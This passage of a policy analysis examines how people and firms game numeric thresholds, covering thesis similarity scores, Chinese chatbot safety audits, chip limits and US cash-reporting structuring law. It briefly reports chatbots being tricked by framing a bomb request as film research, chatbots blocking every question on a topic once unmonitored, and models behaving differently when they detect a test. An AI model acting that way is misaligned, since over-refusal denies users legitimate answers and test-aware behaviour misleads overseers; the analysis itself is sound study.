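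The reports don't describe what the agencies do to the models. An agency might help a company improve its chatbot's general ability to recognise dangerous requests, or it might collect the subjects that come up in audits and train the chatbot on those. The second approach would be equivalent to concentrating effort at the margin, and similar to teachers narrowing their lessons to what an exam tests. No agency in these reports offers to change a result, unlike the sellers who offer Chinese students lower AI scores.

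### How the chatbots behave outside the test

There is some evidence that, outside the test, chatbots answer questions they refuse during it and refuse questions it requires them to answer.

Woo (2025) reports in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* that much of the censorship in Chinese models disappeared when American researchers downloaded them and ran them on their own computers. The researchers concluded that training builds some of the censorship into the models but that companies add much of it afterwards.

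This is awkward for the 90% requirement, because both Chinese documents define generated content as what the model itself produces before any other processing, so a filter that a company places around its model shouldn't count towards the result. The researchers' finding doesn't prove that any company broke this rule, since a downloadable version can differ from the one the company submitted. But it does show that approval of a chatbot in China is weak evidence of how the same company's model behaves on someone else's computer.

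The companies' own chatbots stay close to the official line even for users abroad. In a test described in *Controlling information in the age of AI*, three of them, including Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen, kept strictly to the government's position when asked the same sensitive questions in simplified Chinese from accounts set to New York.

Other evidence suggests that companies' chatbots refuse more questions in daily use than the test allows. Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations* (2024) summarizes a *Financial Times* report in which a developer said that nobody watches the models once they are public, and that some companies then block every question about Xi. One developer's account can't establish how common this is, but companies have a clear incentive to do it, because one bad answer about Xi can get them into serious trouble, while a needless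 refusal does them little harm once the test is over. The 5% limit discourages needless refusals only while somebody is measuring them.

The test may also miss ways that users get around a chatbot's limits. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Woo that recent testing had found Chinese chatbots easier to trick than American ones when users wrote in English. A user might, for example, ask how to build a bomb and say it is for a scene in an action film. The 2024 document did not say which languages the questions had to cover, but the national standard requires them to cover every language the service supports. Researchers who reviewed both countries' models told Woo that the Chinese ones were often safer by some measures, producing less violent and pornographic content.

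AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test, so even a model that passes without cheating may be less safe in ordinary use than its result suggests.

Outsiders can't check whether Chinese chatbots' scores cluster just above 90%, or just inside the two refusal limits, as New York's exam scores clustered at 65, because few safety results are public. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have tested the others privately, and the CAC presumably holds the scores they submitted.

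Chinese authorities have begun building another safety benchmark, meant to cover problems such as data leaks and false answers (Chen 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

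## Threshold designs that weaken the incentive

Central grading stopped New York's teachers from raising exam scores because the teachers had been assigning the scores themselves. A similar change wouldn't work for similarity scores or chip limits, because the author would still write the thesis that the software scores and the company would still design the chip that the regulator measures. Lawmakers who want to keep a threshold in such cases have to change what it measures or what happens to those who cross it.

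### A slope instead of a jump

Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, calls a law *smooth* if a gradual change in conduct brings a gradual change in the consequence, and *bumpy* if a gradual change in conduct sometimes makes no difference and sometimes a dramatic one. Kolber introduced the terms in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014). A flat $100 fine for speeding is bumpy, while a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit is much smoother. Replacing a numeric limit with a standard doesn't remove the bump, because a ban on "driving at an unsafe speed" with a flat $100 fine is still all or nothing.

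Virginia imposes at least a year in prison for selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school. Kolber would instead add one day for each foot inside the boundary, so a sale next to the school would add nearly three years. A dealer ten feet inside the zone would avoid ten days in prison, rather than at least a year, by moving outside it.

The same change works in the thesis model, in which any score above 20 brought a penalty of 100 and lowering a score by *d* points took *d*² units of effort. Suppose the university instead charges 10 units for each point above 20. Removing one more point takes about 2*d* units of effort and saves 10, so the author stops when *d* reaches 5. An author at 30 cuts to 25, spending 25 units of effort and paying 50 in charges. Only authors between 20 and 25 cut all the way to 20, whereas under the fixed penalty everyone up to 30 did.

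Rewriting software undoes this by cutting the effort to *d*²/4. Each further point then takes about *d*/2 units, so the author keeps going until *d* reaches 20.

| Natural score | Jump, by hand | Slope, by hand | Jump, with software | Slope, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 28 | 20 | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| 35 | 35 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 45 | 45 | 40 | 45 | 25 |

With rewording software, everyone who starts at a score of up to 40 ends at 20 under either rule. The slope also leads to more rewording, because authors who start above 40 left their scores alone under the jump but cut them by 20 points under the slope. The university could bring the cut back to five points by setting the penalty at only 2.5 units per point, but then the penalty for a thesis at 35 would be less than 40 units.

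The best evidence that slopes weaken the incentive is Pakistan's 2008 reform, after which the bunching at the old tax notches disappeared. Kleven and Waseem add that earlier studies of kinks had found bunching only where the tax rate changed very sharply and conspicuously, and that even there it was modest.

A jump at a threshold doesn't always lead people to stay just below it. In Finland, a driver who exceeds the speed limit by more than 20 km/h gets a fine based on income, which is much larger than the ordinary one. *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines* (Kaila 2026) found no bunching below that point. The size of the fine affected whether drivers offended again, but not for long. Perhaps many drivers learn about the jump only when they get the ticket, or can't control their speed precisely enough to stay just below it. Replacing that jump with a slope would do little to reduce gaming.

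Slopes are also harder to administer. Kolber attributes the surviving bumps in criminal law partly to the expense of finding facts, since it's easier to establish that a sale took place inside a zone than to measure how far inside. Bumps may also limit officials' discretion and give people clear notice. Eisenberg's *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* also finds many bumps in criminal law, although the law values proportionate punishment. On a slope, every author who scores above 20 has a reason to argue about whether the software should have counted the bibliography. But each would lose only 10 units from a one-point error, whereas an author at a jump could lose 100.

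Some consequences are hard to divide, because a thesis either goes to the examiners or it doesn't. India's four penalty levels are a compromise, but the three thresholds between them are 20 to 30 points apart, too far to work much like a gradual scale.

### A line that nobody knows in advance

A university could keep its flat penalty of 100 and draw the cut-off at random from between 20 and 30 after theses are submitted. A thesis scoring 24 would then have a 40% chance of being over the line and an expected penalty of 40, the same as the sloped penalty for four points. The two rules give the same expected penalty from 20 to 30, so an author who starts at 30 and rewrites by hand again stops at 25. Above 30 the expected penalty stays at 100, and an author at 35 leaves the text alone. Authors who rewrite with software still go down to 20 if they start at 40 or below, as they did when the line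 was fixed.

Kolber describes the same effect in plea bargaining. A defendant with an even chance of a mandatory thirty-year sentence may accept fifteen years. But a defendant who can prove that the sale took place 1,005 feet from a school has no reason to accept extra time for being close to the zone.

Vague laws work somewhat like a random line, because people can't tell beforehand where a court will draw it. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out what this does to a person who weighs costs and benefits and doesn't mind risk. Let *x* be the amount of some harmful activity, *L*(*x*) the harm it does to others and *F*(*x*) the chance that a court will find *x* over the line. If the fine is a constant *K*, the expected fine is *K* × *F*(*x*). The person faces the right incentive at the best level of activity, *x**, if

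*K* = *L*′(*x**) / *F*′(*x**)

where the dashes mean the increase for one more unit of *x*. In the thesis example, suppose each extra point of similarity does 10 units of harm. The chance of a penalty rises by a tenth per point, so *K* should be 10 / 0.1, or 100. If the university drew the line from between 20 and 40 instead, the chance would rise by only a twentieth per point, and it would need a penalty of 200.

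A fine that covers the full harm, as damages for negligence often do, has a less tidy effect. At *x**, one more unit of activity changes the person's expected gain by

[1 − *F*(*x**)] × *L*′(*x**) − *F*′(*x**) × *L*(*x**)

The first part is the extra harm that the person may never have to pay for, and the second is the increased risk of paying for all of it. People go too far if the first part is larger and hold back too much if the second is larger. With a total harm of 100, an extra harm of 10 per unit and an even chance of liability at *x**, the first part is 5. If the line is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range of 10 units, the second part is 10, and people are too cautious. If the range is 50 units wide, the second part is 2, and they go too far. So errors that are equally likely in both directions don't cancel out.

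In Calfee and Craswell's model, *x* is the harmful conduct itself. Their results are less reassuring when the threshold applies to a proxy, because an author who is too cautious about a similarity score may reword more rather than copy less.

Other research on uncertain law is mixed. Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, shows that an uncertain line can raise welfare, although it makes lawful firms more likely to be convicted and unlawful firms less likely. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, concludes that people tend to take more compliant positions when the law is less uncertain.

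Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), find that the effect of legal uncertainty on firms depends on what is uncertain. An uncertain line hurts them if the penalty grows with the size of the violation. In the thesis example, an author at 25 who pays 10 for each point over the line owes nothing if the line is certainly at 25. If the line is equally likely to be at 20 or 30, the author pays 50 or nothing, which averages 25. A penalty that grows with the violation is therefore worse for authors near the line's average position when the line is random than when it is fixed. Baker and Raskolnikov also cite a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, three quarters of which would pay higher taxes in return for clearer rules on tax planning.

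#### Randomness when the adjustment is purely cosmetic

Computer scientists use the term *strategic classification* for problems in which people make cosmetic changes to pass a published test. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) first considers a stricter line. Suppose people have scores from 1 to 100, those at 50 or more deserve to pass, and raising a score by one point takes effort equal to a third of the benefit of passing. With a pass mark of 52, someone at 49 doesn't try, because the effort would equal the whole benefit. Everyone ends up on the correct side, but people at 50 and 51, who already deserved to pass, have to put effort into raising their scores.

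As manipulation gets easier, the threshold has to rise further, until it reaches the top of the scale. Braverman and Garg imagine a judge who guesses people's intelligence from the number of books in their study. Once books are cheap enough, everyone can fill their shelves, and the judge can no longer tell people apart by counting books.

A judge can then weaken the incentive by passing some low scorers at random. Suppose half the population has a low score and doesn't deserve to pass, the other half has a high score and does, and moving from low to high takes effort equal to half the value of passing. Any fixed rule ends up passing everyone or failing everyone, so it is right only half the time. If the judge passes all the high scorers and a random half of the low scorers, moving raises a low scorer's chance of passing from 50% to 100%, which is worth no more than the effort. Nobody gains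 by moving, and the judge is right 75% of the time. If the effort equals only a tenth of the value of passing, however, the judge has to pass 90% of the low scorers to keep them from moving, and accuracy falls to 55%.

To remove the incentive to reword, the expected penalty must not fall between two scores by more than the effort of getting from one to the other. Suppose rewording takes 12 units of effort per point and the penalty is 100 units. The university can then stop all rewording by raising the chance of a penalty gradually from 0 to 100% over slightly more than eight points. If software reduces the effort to 3 units per point, the increase has to be spread over 33 points, from 20 to 53, and a thesis at 30 has only a 30% chance of a penalty. When rewording is this easy, the university has to tolerate either the rewording or the copying. In the *d*² model, the first points take almost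 no effort, so even a very gentle slope leads every author to reword a little.

Braverman and Garg show that a judge will also be tempted to break the promise to use a random rule. If the rule works and nobody alters their score, the judge can see who deserves to pass and would be more accurate with a sharp line. People who expect the judge to switch will start adjusting their scores again. Braverman and Garg suggest blurring the information the judge receives instead, because it is easier to commit to seeing less than to ignore what one has seen. For example, a university could score a few randomly chosen chapters instead of the whole thesis. In one of their examples, blurring also removes a disadvantage for a minority group whose costs of manipulation differ from the majority's.

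China's unpredictable AI detectors have provided an unplanned test of whether uncertainty weakens the incentive. Students kept rewording their work, and many lowered their scores far below the limit to leave a margin. The theoretical models assume people are indifferent to risk, but a student whose degree depends on the result has good reason to avoid it.

A random line also treats like cases differently. Two students could submit on the same day with the same score of 24, and only one would be penalized. Braverman and Garg note that the law may require identical outcomes for identical applicants. If a university publishes the range, students at least have notice of the odds. A secret line gives them no notice, and it doesn't stay secret for long if thousands of students compare results.

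These objections are much weaker if chance determines only whose thesis is checked, not what counts as a violation. Baker and Raskolnikov find that risk-neutral firms are indifferent to uncertainty about detection when that uncertainty is unrelated to their own conduct. Tax authorities, for example, can audit returns at random while every taxpayer knows the rules.

### More measures, or a better one

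A gradual scale and a randomly set threshold both keep the original proxy, so neither makes rewording harder. A lawmaker can add a second measure, but this helps only if the cheapest way to lower one number leaves the other unchanged. One Chinese seller of rewriting services charged only two-thirds more to lower both a thesis's similarity score and its AI rate than to lower the similarity score alone.

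A rule that fails a thesis for exceeding either of two limits is harder to get round, as the 2023 chip rule was, but it also fails more honest authors. If each test wrongly flags 5% of honest theses and the tests' errors are unrelated, about 9.8% of honest authors will fail at least one of two tests, and about 14% will fail at least one of three. If a thesis fails only when it exceeds both limits, only 0.25% of honest authors fail, but a copier then needs to stay under just one limit.

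A proxy works better if faking it takes as much work as satisfying it honestly. A student who can explain an argument in an oral examination, defend it and say where it fails has probably done most of the work the university wanted. Software can help a student prepare but can't answer the examiners' questions in the room. Oral examinations take up examiners' time, though, and examiners' judgements vary more than a percentage does.

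Kolber writes that in sentencing, deciding what to measure comes before deciding how smoothly the penalty should vary with it. Bommasani and colleagues similarly advise California's lawmakers to state the outcome they want and then choose the threshold. Besides training compute, they mention the number of users as a possible measure. Once a model is released, a company could lower that number only by turning customers away, which would reduce the public's exposure to the model.

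### A number that only opens a review

A threshold does less damage if crossing it leads only to a review. Suppose a score above 20 triggers a review, and any author loses 5 units to the delay, but the reviewer imposes the penalty of 100 only after finding copied work. An author at 25 whose matches are all proper quotations would lose 6.25 units by rewording them with software, and would therefore accept the delay. Among honest authors, only those within four or five points of the threshold have a reason to reword their quotations.

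A copier's position hardly changes. Someone who expects the reviewer to find the copying expects to lose 105 units above the line and nothing below it, and will use software to bring a score as high as 40 under 20. To change this, reviewers also have to read some theses below the line. If they read half of them and can recognise reworded copying, a copier at 35 who rewords the text loses 56 units by using the software and about 53 on average from the risk of being caught, slightly more than the 105 lost by doing nothing. The EU's power to designate AI models below its compute line could have a similar effect if officials used it often enough.

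A rebuttable presumption, such as Germany's for short clips, also leaves the final decision to a person, but it determines who has to act first.

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks in the United States must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Crossing the threshold only triggers a report, which accuses nobody and costs the customer no money. Orrick (2026), a law firm, summarises a letter in which members of Congress counted about 21.5 million of these reports in 2025 and cited a 2024 finding by the government's audit office that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of the reports. At that rate, law enforcement would never open more than 20 million of the 2025 reports. Universities are in a better position, because examiners read every thesis anyway.

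Part of the problem is that the line hasn't moved since the 1970s, while consumer prices have risen roughly eightfold, so a limit once reserved for very large payments now catches a used-car sale. In its June letter to the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained that a proposed new rule still didn't address the threshold. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that the bureau's director said in July that senior Treasury officials might take steps to raise the threshold.

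ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a Senate bill, introduced in October 2025, that would raise a Bank Secrecy Act reporting threshold to $30,000 and require the Treasury to adjust it for inflation every five years. Scheduled revision keeps inflation from eroding a threshold, and people can plan for it. But it doesn't deter people from aiming just below the threshold, because they will know the new number as well as the old one. The Commerce Department, by contrast, revised its chip limits in response to avoidance, and chip companies couldn't plan for the changes.

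To prevent evasion, the Treasury can also order banks or other businesses in a particular area to report transactions of whatever amount it chooses. Someone there who splits deposits to stay below $10,000 could then still exceed the lower local threshold.

### Punishing the attempt to stay below

People avoid the cash report even though it carries no penalty, usually by splitting a large sum into smaller ones. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, some federal appeal courts held that this was not a crime, which hampered prosecutions for laundering drug money. Congress made it a crime in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* now bars anyone from structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another law or if the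 splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity that exceeds a second threshold, $100,000 in twelve months.

Depositing $9,000 is legal, so the offence depends entirely on purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) shows how much purpose can matter. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a casino in Reno, Nevada, and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official explained that the casino would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but not a payment by cashier's check. The casino then lent him a limousine and an employee to go round the local banks, and he bought a cashier's check for less than $10,000 at each of several.

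Ratzlaf admitted splitting the money to avoid the reports. A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. The law at the time punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the majority held that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew that splitting the money was illegal.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion gave examples of people who split deposits for reasons unrelated to crime. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to make a tax audit less likely. Someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide money from a former spouse. Ginsburg also cited an 1862 tax of two cents on bank checks of $20 or more. A person who owed $20 could lawfully avoid the tax by writing two $10 checks.

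According to the Justice Department, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators hadn't gathered evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offence in September 1994, and prosecutors have since had to prove only that the person meant to evade the report. Both Ratzlaf and Ginsburg's shopkeeper would lose under that version.

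The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) later used the offence against many people like the shopkeeper, mainly through civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property without convicting its owner. In April 2017 the inspector general who oversees the IRS (TIGTA) published an audit, announced in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). The money had been earned legally in 91% of the 278 sampled investigations where the auditors could determine its source, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. In 231 of them, the auditors also found no tax violation. The government seized $17.3 million in those 231 cases, an average of about $75,000, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017).

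In about a third of the cases, the owners had given ordinary reasons for small deposits, such as insurance policy limits or fear of robbery. ABA Banking Journal reports that the auditors found no sign that the IRS had checked these explanations. Owners had to prove their innocence, and TIGTA notes that many gave up. The IRS had announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances.

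This doesn't show that the IRS had the law wrong, because the offence doesn't require the money to come from crime. The rule punished people for deliberately staying below a threshold meant to detect hidden criminal money, even when there was none. Ginsburg's shopkeeper and a drug dealer could also make the same series of $9,500 deposits, so the pattern alone can't be used to tell them apart.

A university that punished rewording would have the same problem with students who polish their prose. It might sometimes have better evidence, because ordering a target score from a rewriting service leaves little doubt about purpose. Suppose the university adds a penalty of 200 for cosmetic rewording and can prove three cases in ten. Rewording with software then carries an expected extra penalty of 60, while replacing copied text with original work still takes *d*² units and carries no risk. Authors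 with natural scores up to about 29 do better to write their own text. Those with scores between about 29 and 33 still reword, and those with higher scores leave the text alone and take the ordinary penalty.

### Which designs deter rewording

The next table shows how every design in the thesis model affects two authors who have copied text and use rewriting software. The second measure raises the price of rewording by two-thirds, as the Chinese seller's second service did.

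| Design | Copier with a natural score of 25 | Copier with a natural score of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed line at 20, penalty of 100 | Rewords to 20 | Rewords to 20 |
| Charge of 10 per point above 20 | Rewords to 20 | Rewords to 20 |
| Line drawn at random between 20 and 30 | Rewords to 20 | Rewords to 20 |
| Second measure that the same software can lower | Rewords to 20 | Rewords to 20 |
| Review of every thesis above 20 and half of those below | Writes original text | Leaves the text and takes the penalty |
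| Penalty of 200 for rewording, proved in three cases out of ten | Writes original text | Leaves the text and takes the penalty |

The designs in the first four rows treat a reworded thesis the same as an original one with the same score. A slope or a random line spreads scores out when they are hard to change, but a university can't count on that once software does the rewording. These designs suit cases where people respond to a jump in consequences with costly changes that nobody wants, such as British businesses that turn down customers to stay below the VAT threshold.

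The last two designs deter rewording because somebody looks past the score, so they work only as well as that person judges. Suppose reviewers recognise reworded copying only half the time. The author with a score of 35 then goes back to rewording, with an expected loss of about 84 units against 105 for leaving the text alone. The author with a score of 25 is still better off writing original text, at about 28 units against 34.
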